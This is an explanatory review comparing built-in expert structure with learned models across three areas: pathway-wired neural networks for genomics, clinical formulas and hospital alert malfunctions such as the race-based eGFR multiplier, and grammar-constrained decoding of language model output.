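R² is the share of the variation that a model accounts for. The C-index is the probability that a model correctly predicts which of two patients will survive longer, so random guessing would score 0.5.

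Random wiring's three wins are small, and one of them, over MPVNN, is an average of results that varied across ten types of tumour. The random version scored higher on six, including colorectal cancer (0.746 against 0.651), and the two tied on lung cancer. The pathway version scored higher on the other three, including liver cancer (0.710 against 0.598). A developer who had tested only liver cancer would have reported that pathway wiring clearly improved the score.

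The lack of a significant difference also doesn't prove that the two versions are equally good. P-NET's scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of more than 0.02, so a real advantage of 0.01 could easily go undetected in 20 runs. The results are evidence against a large benefit from the pathways, but a small one remains possible.

Caranzano and colleagues also checked whether their random wiring happened to be unusually good. For the five networks that were fast enough to train, they made 30 more random wirings and ran each one 20 times. The original wiring was typical. They then removed the most predictive inputs step by step, in case a few highly predictive genes had hidden the contribution of the pathways. The pathway and random versions performed about equally well at every step.

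They suggest several reasons why the pathways did not help. Databases leave out many genes, some of which may matter for the disease. Pathways also change with the state of the cell, whereas a database gives one fixed description. The networks may therefore have been built from entries that are correct in general but wrong for a particular tumour.

### Fixing fewer links

Both versions in that comparison are equally sparse, so it can't show whether sparsity itself helps. *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects* (Verplaetse, Passemiers and colleagues, 2023), a study of inflammatory bowel disease, also included a dense network. The study trained networks to tell 3,318 patients from 480 people without the disease, using variants in their genes. Its pathway network reduced each of 23,177 genes to a single value and passed it to one KEGG pathway node.

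| Wiring between genes and pathway layer | Weights and offsets | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 6,515,063 | 0.743 |
| KEGG | 25,503 | 0.758 |
| Random, same number of links | 25,503 | 0.759 |
| No pathway layer | 24,379 | 0.753 |

Both sparse networks did better than the dense one, and it made no difference whether their links came from KEGG or were random. The differences are modest, though. Even the network without a pathway layer came within 0.006 of the best result in the table.

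The KEGG network represented biology poorly. KEGG had no pathway for 15,219 of the genes, about two-thirds of them. The researchers linked all of these to one dummy node, and when a gene had several pathways, they picked one at random. A second network with every gene-pathway relation in KEGG did no better (0.756), and a third, which also had a layer of known interactions between genes, did worse (0.729). These results suggest that more biological detail would not have helped with this amount of data, but they are weak evidence about what a database with full coverage could do.

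Verplaetse and colleagues also let training choose the links, using two methods that kept the total number of links the same. Both gave lower accuracy than random wiring. They attribute this to training having another way to fit noise when it can choose the links. If they are right, random wiring helped, despite containing no expert knowledge, because it restricted the network in a way that training could not change.

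Learned pruning can work in other settings. Selby and colleagues describe ParsVNN, which starts from a biologically wired model of drug response and removes redundant parts. It cut the number of genes by up to 90% and improved accuracy on five datasets. So a curated source may supply a reasonable starting set of links but include many that the task doesn't need.

The databases may also give the wrong number of links. They usually leave out 97–99% of the possible links between genes and pathways. Caranzano and colleagues tried random networks that left out between 60% and 99%. For two of the five networks they tested, another level did significantly better than the database's, and for the other three the level made little difference. They compared the levels on the test data, which overstates how well the best level performs, but their advice that developers tune the number of links like any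 other setting is sensible.

Another advantage of random wiring is that researchers can generate as many different versions as they like. Verplaetse and colleagues trained 100 randomly wired networks and averaged their predictions, which raised the AUC to 0.774, significantly above that of the single KEGG network.

### Cases where real wiring won

Some studies have found that biological wiring improves accuracy, including one on P-NET. Pedersen and colleagues trained P-NET 30 times with Reactome's links and 30 times with scrambled ones, and the scrambled networks performed significantly worse. But Caranzano and colleagues found no significant difference in the same network.

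Pedersen and colleagues changed the starting weights between runs but always tested on the same 102 patients, so their result could depend on who those patients were. Caranzano and colleagues drew a new set of patients for every run. The two groups may also have scrambled the wiring differently. Pedersen and colleagues report that they kept the total number of links, while Caranzano and colleagues also kept the size of each pathway. Caranzano and colleagues' result deserves more weight because it covers many more combinations of patients, but nobody has yet shown which difference in method explains the disagreement.

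P-NET's developers have since run their own comparison (Glettig et al.), testing the rebuilt P-NET against a randomly wired network with the same number of links, a dense network, random forests and support vector machines. P-NET had the highest median AUC, at 0.91, but every method exceeded 0.85, and the developers say the sparse networks performed similarly to the traditional methods.

Biological wiring had a more favourable result in a network for predicting cognitive decline. Vashishath, Beaver and colleagues (2026), in *HINN prioritizes multi-omics biomarkers associated with cognitive decline*, used blood data from 452 people to predict their scores on four cognitive tests. They linked genetic variants to nearby sites of DNA methylation (chemical marks that can affect gene activity), then to genes and pathways. Shuffling these links while keeping the same sparsity clearly increased the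 squared error on two of the tests. On the other two, the shuffled network's error was closer to the original's.

When measured by absolute error, however, some of the networks with altered wiring did slightly better than the original on three of the four tests. Absolute and squared error can disagree because squaring gives large errors more weight. If one model misses by 1, 1, 1 and 9 points, its mean absolute error is 3 and its mean squared error is 21. A model that misses by 4 points every time has a higher absolute error, 4, but a lower squared error, 16. Vashishath and colleagues infer that biological wiring may mainly prevent large errors. That would matter for safety, but the evidence comes from 136 test patients in one cohort. Many of the links are also guesses based on distance along the DNA, not relations biologists have confirmed.

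Curated knowledge has made a larger difference where it bears directly on what is being predicted. In *Finetuning Foundation Models for Temporal Clinical Transcriptomics Data*, a network had to predict the activity of hidden genes. On data from patients with ulcerative colitis, it reached an R² of 0.72 with a real map of which proteins interact, compared with 0.16 with a map that had the same number of links placed at random. This is unsurprising, since a gene's neighbours on a real map can carry information about the gene itself.

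*Knowledge-guided learning with curated prior genetic biomarkers for robust model interpretation* reports a smaller benefit from choosing the right genes. Replacing curated sets of cancer genes with random sets lowered the accuracy of survival predictions. For liver cancer, the C-index of one model fell from 0.653 to 0.638. This test compared sets of genes for the model to attend to, so it doesn't show whether wiring the genes into pathways would help.

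Real wiring also helped in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), where a simulated fly with the real connectome steered more accurately than one with scrambled wiring, even though the scramble kept each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing connections. On sharp turns, its heading error was 8.29, compared with 13.55 for the scrambled version. But a connectome is a measurement of one brain that already controls a fly's body, whereas Reactome is a summary of many experiments that its curators did not compile to predict which tumours spread.

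### Whether the biology improves explanations

A pathway network that predicts no better than a random one could still be worth using if it explained its predictions better. Caranzano and colleagues examined this in four networks by comparing which inputs ranked as important in the pathway and random versions. For DeepKEGG, they checked each version's 100 highest-ranked features against a database of genes linked to disease, and found 21 known tumour features in the pathway version's list and 20 in the random version's. In PINNet, which predicts Alzheimer's disease, genes already linked to the disease scored significantly higher than other genes in both versions. For the other two networks, the correlations between the pathway and random versions' rankings were 0.4 and 0.56.

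These results show that a network doesn't need pathway knowledge to pick out relevant genes. That makes sense because scrambling the links doesn't change the inputs, so the value for TP53 still describes TP53. Only the pathway nodes lose their meaning. Caranzano and colleagues left a fifth network, PathCNN, out of this comparison because its explanations name whole pathways, and scrambled pathways have no biological counterparts to check them against.

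Glettig and colleagues did examine pathway nodes, and their results are the main support for the claim that biological wiring improves explanations. They retrained each network several times and divided each node's average importance by its standard deviation across runs. Several nodes in P-NET had consistently high scores, while importance was spread more evenly and less consistently in the random network. The developers take this as a sign that P-NET's connections represent relevant biology.

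They found no such advantage for genes. For each method, they compared the 20 highest-ranked genes from every pair of runs by dividing the number of genes on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists that share 10 genes would score 10/30, or 0.33. Random forests and support vector machines gave the most stable lists. P-NET and the random network were both more stable than the dense network, so sparsity alone may explain that improvement.

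A score can be stable without being meaningful, which weakens the argument about pathway nodes. P-NET's node scores were also reproducible when Esser-Skala and Fortelny shuffled the labels, because the scores reflected each node's position in the network, and some nodes in Reactome have far more connections than others. In the version of P-NET that Caranzano and colleagues analysed, half of the pathways have 28 genes or fewer, but the average is about 60. A random network that keeps only the total number of links will have nodes of more similar size, so fewer of them will stand out in every run. P-NET's consistent nodes could therefore be the well-connected ones.

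Stability also depends on how researchers train a network. da Costa Avelar, Ou-Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Biologically Informed Deep Neural Networks for Multi-Omic Integration*, trained 2,560 pathway networks on breast cancer data. As in Fortelny and Bock's simulations, switching off random nodes during training made the retrained networks agree more closely with one another, though switching off too many could reduce accuracy. The biological knowledge was the same throughout, so the closer agreement had to come from the training method.

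A better test would combine the two controls. Researchers could train P-NET and a scrambled copy, in which every node keeps its number of links, on the real labels and, separately, on shuffled ones. If Reactome's biology makes the nodes informative, shuffling the labels should change the node scores more in P-NET than in the copy. The copy would need to keep the same random links in every run, because otherwise its node scores would vary just from the change in inputs.

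Glettig and colleagues offer more direct evidence from a task where biologists already know much of the answer. They trained P-NET to predict whether cancer cells have a mutation in TP53. The three most important genes all have known ties to p53, and the top pathway node was p53's response to DNA damage. But the trafficking of AMPA receptors, which are found on nerve cells and have no obvious connection with the task, ranked third in the same layer. The correct pathways are encouraging, although a pathway node can score highly just because one important gene feeds into it.

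An auditor can rule out direct influences in a randomly wired network with the same certainty as in P-NET. The pathway database adds names for the nodes, but an auditor cannot tell whether a node's value tracks the pathway it is named after by comparing the two networks' accuracy or stability.

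## Clinical formulas and alerts written by experts

Anyone can see what a clinical formula computes, which was not true of P-NET's pathway nodes. Every number in an installed formula is fixed and published, so a doctor can reproduce the result with a calculator. If errors in built-in structure are easy to find and correct, that should be most true of clinical formulas.

### A multiplier for race

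The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly is difficult, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. Doctors call this estimate the eGFR.

The first widely used equation, known as MDRD after the study it came from, appeared in 1999. One of its six inputs was whether the patient was African American. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) write that the justification was that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons", which they call a misconception with no evidence behind it. Earlier studies had, however, found higher average blood creatinine in Black participants than in others with the same measured GFR,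 according to *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research*. Muscle mass was a proposed explanation for that difference, but none of the equation's inputs measured it.

The MDRD equation raised the estimate for every Black patient by 21%. Its successor, which the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published in 2009, raised it by 16%. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in observational and interventional studies* reports that the collaboration fitted the 2009 equation to 8,254 people from 10 studies and tested it on 3,896 people from 16 studies. The multiplier therefore came from data, much as a learned weight does, but it became built-in structure because it stayed fixed while laboratories copied the equation.

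For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the 2009 equation is

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if he is Black

Suppose a man of 54 has a creatinine level of 3.6. His eGFR is about 18 without the multiplier for Black patients and 18 × 1.159, or 20.9, with it. In the United States, patients can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant when their eGFR falls to 20, so a white man with these results could start and a Black man could not. The Black man would have to wait until his estimate without the multiplier fell to 20 / 1.159, or about 17.3. If it was falling by 2 points a year, he would start about 16 months later than a white man whose kidneys were failing at the same rate.

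Laboratories spread the equation by automatically reporting an eGFR whenever a doctor ordered a creatinine test. Some reports gave two values, one for African American patients and one for everyone else, so any reader could see how the multiplier changed the patient's result.

### The 2021 replacement

Critics argued that race is a social category and a poor guide to anyone's body. They also pointed out that Black Americans have high rates of kidney failure but less access to transplants, and that the multiplier might be part of the reason. In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force. It worked for ten months and judged each option on six criteria, including accuracy against measured GFR, ease of adoption and consequences for patients. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* reports that the task force advised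 every US laboratory to switch immediately to a new CKD-EPI equation, and that it relied mainly on a study by Inker and colleagues, who had refitted the equation without race. For the same man, the new equation is

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

This gives 19.2 whatever his race. He now qualifies for waiting time if he is Black. If he is white, his estimate has risen from 18 to 19.2, so some white patients will reach the threshold slightly later than before.

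Inker and colleagues compared the equations with measured GFR. The table shows the median error of each, in the same units as the eGFR.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

For all three, at least 85% of the estimates in each group came within 30% of the measured value. The multiplier was therefore too large for these participants, but deleting it would have produced a bigger error in the opposite direction. Refitting left an error of about the same size for Black patients, now too low instead of too high, and added one for everybody else. (Many participants had much healthier kidneys than a transplant candidate, and errors near the threshold of 20 would usually be smaller.)

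Some experts saw the change as an unscientific concession to campaigners for racial justice. Some data also supported their opposition. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* summarises a study by Hsu and colleagues, which found that equations without race were more biased and less accurate, even after accounting for other influences on creatinine. An estimate that is too low can also do harm, because doctors use eGFR to set drug doses. The European federation of clinical laboratories kept the 2009 equation but reported no separate value for Black patients. *CYSTATIN C* reports that the 2009 equation is more accurate than the new one for non-Black patients.

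Inker's and Hsu's groups both saw more promise in a second blood test, which measures a protein called cystatin C. Race made no difference to the accuracy of estimates based on this protein. *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* reports that equations combining cystatin C with creatinine are more accurate than the older ones and leave smaller differences between Black and other patients. This suggests that the equation's underlying fault was a missing input. Race had been a crude substitute for whatever made creatinine differ between people, and removing race did not supply the missing measurement.

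### Giving back the waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the US waiting list, banned race-based estimates for new registrations from July 27, 2022. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* points out that this did nothing for Black patients already on the list, who may have joined it late. A second OPTN policy took effect on January 5, 2023 and gave transplant centres 365 days to review their lists. For each Black candidate, staff had to look for an old result above 20 with the multiplier and at or below 20 without it. If they found one, the candidate's waiting time would start from the date of that result. Good Morning America reported the case of one patient whose start date moved from April 2019 to 2015.

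By January 2024, centres had processed 14,494 corrections. ConsultantLive describes a later national study that counted 21,119 candidates with corrected waiting times. They gained a median of 1.7 years and a mean of about 2.4 years, for a total of 51,061 years. The American Kidney Fund reports that the policy was associated with about five more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black patients. According to Particle.news' *OPTN Lookback to Fix Race-Based Kidney Test Boosted Black Transplants*, the transplant rate for other patients did not change significantly, but fewer than a third of eligible Black candidates received a correction.

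A study at one large centre in Chicago helps explain why so many missed out. Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 Black candidates there whom the national list showed as possibly eligible. Only 109 received time back. For 104 others, staff could find no qualifying laboratory result, often because the patient had had blood tests at clinics whose records the centre could not see. The rest had died, left the list or already received a transplant. Recalculating an eGFR takes seconds but requires the original result, and some clinics elsewhere have reportedly erased their old race-based results.

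KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools, which implies that others still use them.

### A learned system that predicted cost

In one well-known case, a learned system also disadvantaged Black patients. US health systems use commercial algorithms to decide which patients should get extra help with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one that affected millions of people. It did not use race as an input, yet Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

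The disparity arose because the developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but trained the algorithm to predict future health costs as a stand-in for need. Black patients have worse access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally ill white patients. The algorithm learned this pattern and gave Black patients lower scores. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

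This fault came partly from people, who chose cost as the training target just as people chose race as an input to the kidney equation. Both choices looked reasonable because they fitted the available data. The cases differ in how much of the consequences outsiders could see.

The race multiplier was in the published equation from the start, and anyone could work out its effect on a patient. Obermeyer and colleagues needed individual patients' scores and medical records to find the fault in the algorithm, and outsiders can rarely get these. Knowing that the algorithm's target was cost would have raised suspicion, but it would not have shown how large the disparity was.

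The visible fault still lasted 22 years, from the publication of MDRD in 1999 to the task force's advice in 2021. The algorithm's fault is harder to date, but it probably lasted at least several years, since the audit used records from 2013 to 2015 and appeared in 2019. Both faults spread widely. Laboratories that copied the same equation made the same error for the same patient. Obermeyer and colleagues describe the algorithm as typical of its industry, so competing products that predicted cost may well have shared the bias.

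Laboratories could replace one equation with another, and transplant centres could then recalculate each old result to see who had lost time and how much. Repairing the algorithm, however, meant retraining it to predict a new target. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with its developer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%. To compensate the patients whom the original had passed over, a health system would have to run a corrected version on their old records, and which patients qualified would depend on the measure of need the developers had chosen.

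The formula's readability was most clearly an advantage after people had decided to change it. Before that, the main obstacle was disagreement about whether the multiplier was an error. Specialists had reason to believe it made estimates more accurate, and they were at least partly right. Critics could challenge the multiplier because it was published, but they still had to persuade the organisations that could replace it.

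### An alert that lost its drug

The kidney equation was open to criticism from the start. Other expert-written rules are correct at first but fail later, even though no one has changed them. The best evidence of this comes from hospital alerts, which apply if-then rules, like those in the old expert systems, to patients' electronic records.

Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*. The first involved amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeat that often disturbs the thyroid gland. The hospital wanted patients on the drug to have a thyroid test every year, so its staff wrote a rule that amounted to this:

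IF the patient has taken drug 40 for at least a year AND has had no thyroid test in the past year, THEN suggest a thyroid test

The number 40 was the record system's internal code for amiodarone. In November 2009 the code changed to 7099, and nobody updated the rule.

A patient who had started the drug in 2008 still had code 40 in the record, so the alert kept working. A patient who started in January 2010 had code 7099 and therefore never met the rule's first condition. This had no effect until January 2011, when that patient's first reminder was due and did not appear. Alerts then became gradually rarer as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and patients with the new code replaced them, so there was no single day on which a doctor would have noticed that the alerts had stopped.

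Wright found the fault by chance in February 2013, while demonstrating the system, and staff fixed it the next day. To estimate how many alerts were lost, the researchers fitted a linear model to the number of daily alerts before and after the malfunction, allowing for growth over time and quieter weekends. The model predicted 33,293 alerts during the malfunction, but the system produced only 23,519, a shortfall of 9,774, or 29%. Fewer than 9,774 patients missed a reminder, because the same alert can appear several times for one patient.

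The rule's medical advice stayed sound, but the rule failed because it relied on an unstated assumption that the code 40 would keep meaning amiodarone. In effect, the rule contained a copy of one entry from the hospital's drug dictionary, and the copy went out of date when the dictionary changed. A network wired from an old release of Reactome has the same weakness, but its missing links usually reduce accuracy somewhat, while the alert failed completely for every patient with the new code.

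### Silent and noisy failures

After finding the amiodarone fault, Wright and colleagues plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared and looked for odd patterns. An alert that reminded doctors to test two-year-olds for lead, as Massachusetts law requires, had stopped in 2009 and started again in 2011. The table lists it with the other cases.

| Alert | What went wrong | How long it lasted | Estimated effect |
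|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone | Drug code changed | Over three years | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test at age two | Someone edited the rule, apparently by mistake | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
| Chlamydia screening | Software upgrade | A few days | 5,618 extra alerts |
| Drugs such as aspirin for heart disease | Outside drug-classification service failed | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

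The two alerts that stopped firing stayed broken for years, while the two that began firing too often drew complaints almost at once. After the software upgrade, which affected every alert in the system, one healthy two-month-old boy's record filled with reminders to order mammograms and cholesterol tests. Doctors who see such reminders know that something is wrong, but when a reminder fails to appear, they usually have no reason to think one was due.

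The lead alert also shows that a readable rule can be hard to audit. Somebody had added conditions about the child's sex and smoking but left both without a value to match. The software treated them as false, so the alert could never appear. The researchers tried to find out how this had happened, but the log in which staff were supposed to record every edit contained no change to the rule since 2006, and a second log, which the software kept automatically, had a fault that scrambled the order of events. They had to restore old backup tapes to learn what the rule had contained, and they never established who had changed it or why. The mistake was visible to anyone who read the rule in 2010, but by 2013 somebody had removed the extra conditions, again without recording it.

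Other hospitals had these problems too. Wright and colleagues surveyed a small, unrepresentative sample of 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software, and 27 had experienced at least one malfunction. Wright, Ai and colleagues then collected 68 malfunctions from 14 US sites for *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*. Users had reported 37 of them, and in 31 the alert had worked correctly at first. In 33 cases an alert appeared when it should not have, and in 18 an alert failed to appear. The true share of missing alerts is probably higher, since users seldom report an alert they never saw.

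### When the data changes and the rule does not

In ten of the 68 cases, nobody had updated the rule to reflect a new code or term. At one hospital, the laboratory adopted a newer thyroid test and changed its code from TSH to TSH3. An alert that suggested the test for patients who had not had it recently could not recognise the new results, so it kept appearing for patients who had just been tested. The amiodarone alert disappeared instead, because its outdated code identified the patients who needed a reminder rather than those who did not.

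New products cause the same trouble. When a new brand of the epilepsy drug carbamazepine came on the market, a hospital added it to the list of drugs that doctors could order but not to the rule that reminded them to check the drug's level in the blood, so the reminder appeared only for patients on the older brands. In another case, a system began to store weight in kilograms instead of pounds. A 150-pound adult would then be recorded as 68, and a rule for patients under 100 pounds would wrongly apply.

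Sometimes a hospital's practice changes while every code stays the same. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) screened about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff at the Mayo Clinic. One warned when a patient with an infection was not under the right isolation precautions. In April 2023 staff began dismissing it much more often, and it came to account for almost 10% of all dismissed alerts. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no change to the software, but around that time the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19. The end of masking was probably not the only cause, because most dismissals came from one site, where many nurses were new and regarded isolation checks as somebody else's job. The researchers recommended sending the alert only to infection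 control staff, for whom its designers had originally intended it.

A learned model would have had these problems too. If it had learned to associate code 40 with thyroid trouble, it would have had no such association for code 7099 on the day of the change. Retraining on newer records might eventually have added one without anyone having to notice the problem, which is an advantage over a rule that someone must edit. But until then, the model's predictions could have worsened unnoticed, as the alert did.

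Because the rules were written out, hospital staff could have searched all 201 alerts for the number 40 before changing the code and listed every rule that would break. Wright and colleagues recommend software that performs this check, along with tests of existing rules after each change and automatic monitoring of how often alerts appear. Monitoring works well when a failure is sudden. At one of the 14 sites, an outside service that assessed orders for medical scans lost its connection for four days. Nobody complained, but the monitoring software raised an alarm because a rule that normally produced more than 1,000 alerts a day had produced none. A slow decline such as the amiodarone alert's is much harder to catch this way, because each day's count is almost the same as the previous day's.

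## Language model output restricted by a grammar

In constrained decoding, a learned language model determines the content of the output, and designers fix only its form. They usually do this with a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid string of text. Developers use the technique mostly when another program has to read the output. If a model that books appointments leaves out one bracket, the booking software may be unable to read the request.

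### Masking one token at a time

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks a token, either at random according to those probabilities or by always taking the most likely one, and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the next token.

In constrained decoding, a parser keeps track of where the text stands in the grammar and works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output. The software sets the probability of all the others to zero, which is called masking, and scales up the rest so that they again sum to 1. If h is the prompt plus everything written so far, and p(t | h) is the model's probability for token t, the masked probability is

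q(t | h) = p(t | h) / α(h) if the grammar allows t, and 0 otherwise

Here α(h) is the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) calls it the feasible mass. The mask changes nothing when α is 1, but when α is 0.01, it removes 99% of the probability and makes each remaining token a hundred times more probable.

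Suppose a model has to read a patient's notes and record in JSON, a common data format, whether the patient is allergic to penicillin. The notes don't mention allergies, but the grammar allows only two outputs, {"allergic": true} and {"allergic": false}. The probabilities below are invented.

| Step | What the model would probably write | What the grammar allows | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The (90%), { (4%) | { | 0.04 |
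| 2 | "allergic" (95%) | "allergic" | 0.95 |
| 3 | : (99%) | : | 0.99 |
| 4 | null (80%), false (15%), true (5%) | true, false | 0.20 |
| 5 | } (98%) | } | 0.98 |

At step 1 the model would have started an English sentence, but the mask forces a bracket. At step 4 the model's most probable token is null, the JSON word for a missing value, but the designers left it out of the grammar. The probability of "false" therefore rises from 0.15 to 0.15 / 0.20, or 75%. In those cases the record will state that the patient has no allergy, and nothing in it will show that null was the model's most probable token.

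### What the mask guarantees

The parser allows a token only if the text can still be completed validly after it. Any output the model finishes is therefore valid, but some outputs reach the developer's length limit first. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) found that 92.2% of masked outputs were valid, but only 81.4% of those in the document format LaTeX. The length limit is a likely reason for the shortfall.

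This guarantee covers only the form of the output, so the allergy record would be valid JSON even if it were false. In one test, Lee and colleagues had the commercial model GPT-5.4 nano answer maths problems in XML, another data format. Masking lowered its accuracy by 59 points compared with free text. The model began filling the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of a calculation, and software that checked only the form would have accepted them. The researchers suspect that the model's training in structured output focused on JSON.

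A mask can block particular words without making the content harmless. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), Nguyen, Silva and colleagues asked four small models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", then masked both words and allowed only ten others, such as "Good" and "Disappointing". The models still gave the right verdict on 76% to 86% of the reviews, compared with 82% to 95% without a mask. The researchers consider this promising for filtering prohibited content, but it also shows that a model can often express a forbidden meaning in the remaining words.

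A grammar that doesn't allow refusals can make a system less safe, because the model must then answer requests it would otherwise have refused.

Masking can enforce any rule that software can check as the model generates text, such as a rule that an answer must follow the links of a medical knowledge graph. Robot designers block forbidden actions in a similar way.

### Seventeen valid strings

Masking also changes which valid outputs the model is likely to produce. Özgü, Wu and colleagues explain this in *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) with a model that writes five binary digits and is equally likely to choose 0 or 1 each time, so each of the 32 possible strings has a probability of 1/32. The grammar allows 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1, so 17 strings are valid.

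If the software let the model generate text without restrictions and then discarded every invalid string, each valid string would make up 1/17 of those left, or about 6%. These shares reflect the model's relative probabilities for valid strings, so a faithful method should reproduce them.

Masking does not make the 17 valid strings equally likely. At the first step it allows both digits, because each can begin a valid string, and the model picks 0 half the time. After a first 0, the grammar allows only 0s, so the model has to write 00000. That string therefore appears half the time, and each of the other 16 appears 1/32 of the time, or about 3%.

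The general rule is that masking gives a complete valid output the probability

p(output) / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)

where the αs are the feasible masses at each step on the way to it. For 00000, α is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the other four, which gives (1/32) / (1/16) = 1/2. For a string that begins with 1, every α is 1 and the probability stays at 1/32. Masking therefore does most to inflate the outputs on whose path it had to block the most.

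The same thing happens in real programming. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and Li (2025) asked a model to complete a line of code that computes the rank of a matrix with PyTorch, a machine learning library. The function for this is named matrix_rank in older versions but linalg.matrix_rank in the installed version. The mask allowed only functions that exist in the installed version.

| Function | Exists in this version | Without mask | With mask |
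|---|---|---|---|
| matrix_rank | No | 57.44% | 0% |
| linalg.matrix_rank | Yes | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| matrix_power | Yes | 0.20% | 57.70% |

The model usually began with "matrix", which the mask allowed because several existing functions start that way. After "matrix_", the model gave 99.59% of the probability to "rank", but the mask blocked that token, so the model had to continue with one that had a very low probability. It usually produced matrix_power, which multiplies a matrix by itself.

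Without the mask, the model's most common mistake would have been to call a function that no longer exists, and the program would have stopped with an error. With the mask, the program may run and return the wrong number, and the failure could go unnoticed, as it did when the thyroid reminders stopped. The finished line of code looks normal, but a developer could still detect the problem by recording α at each step. After "matrix_", α was below 0.5%, a clear sign that the mask had overridden the model's prediction.

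### Estimating whether a prefix can still succeed

To give every valid string the correct probability, the software would have to multiply each token's masked probability by the chance that the model, continuing without the grammar after that token, would produce a valid output. In the binary example, that chance is 1/16 after a first 0 and 1 after a first 1. Multiplying each by 1/2 gives 1/32 and 16/32, which become the required 1/17 and 16/17 when scaled to sum to 1.

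Adding up the probabilities of all the valid endings is easy when only 16 endings are possible. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion possible two-token endings and about 33 trillion three-token endings, and real outputs can be hundreds of tokens long. Nobody can add up that many probabilities, so practical methods estimate the total.

AdapTrack does this by backtracking. It initially assumes that every unexplored beginning can be completed. When it meets blocked tokens, it lowers its estimate for the current text and recalculates the probability of each earlier choice. In the PyTorch example, the probability of starting with "matrix" drops from 60.46% to 0.55% once the method finds that "rank" is forbidden. It then keeps its original choice with probability 0.55 / 60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise goes back to pick a different first token. Li and colleagues prove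 that this gives the outputs explored so far the right probabilities relative to one another. The estimates for unexplored text remain too high, so the correction is approximate.

Özgü and colleagues' method, SHIM, learns the correction in advance. For each grammar, they let the model write 1,000 outputs without a mask and recorded which ones were valid. They then trained a small predictor to estimate the chance of a valid ending from the parser's current state, any half-finished word and the next token. During generation, SHIM multiplies the masked probabilities by this estimate. The estimate can be wrong when two texts leave the parser in the same state, because SHIM treats them alike even if the model would continue them differently.

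The simpler of SHIM's two full versions came closer than plain masking to the model's own probabilities on 12 of 14 grammars for short logical formulas. It was also slightly faster, taking 2.5 seconds per output against 3.0 for plain masking. An older method that learns by repeated sampling took 16.6 seconds. Results on four database queries were mixed, and plain masking did best on one.

Both methods still guarantee valid form, because they never choose a token that the mask forbids. They also restore the model's own judgement, but in the allergy example this would change nothing important, because the grammar would still have no way to record that the answer is unknown.

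### The dispute over accuracy

Developers have long suspected that structured output makes models reason less well. Lee and colleagues tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They gave six open-weight models (which anyone can download) questions in maths, science and logic, and asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. They gave credit for correct answers even when the format was broken, so that the score would measure only reasoning.

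| Condition | Correct answers | Valid format |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form answer | 61.5% | – |
| Format requested | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Format requested and masked | 55.7% | 92.2% |

The request alone caused 4.2 points of the average total loss of 5.8. Masking added 1.6 points to the loss but greatly increased the share of valid outputs. Some losses were larger than the average. With Qwen3-8B, for instance, asking for JSON on the maths problems caused a loss of 9.1 points, and masking raised it to 15.6.

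One explanation for the loss of accuracy is that asking for structure changes how much the model writes. The structured answer was shorter in 71% of about 110,000 pairs. Answers switched from right to wrong most often where the length changed most, and this pattern was nearly the same with and without masking. The loss may also be disappearing. Three newer commercial models lost little or no accuracy when Lee and colleagues only asked for a format, and some did better on the logic puzzles.

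Reddy and colleagues blame the mask and measure its effect as a projection cost, the sum over all steps of log(1/α). A step where α is 1 adds 0 to the sum, and a step where it is 0.04, like the first one in the allergy example, adds 3.2. The average projection cost over masked outputs equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the masked model and the original, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They argue that when the mask forces an improbable token on the model, the model also has to continue a text it would rarely have written, which can make its later predictions worse.

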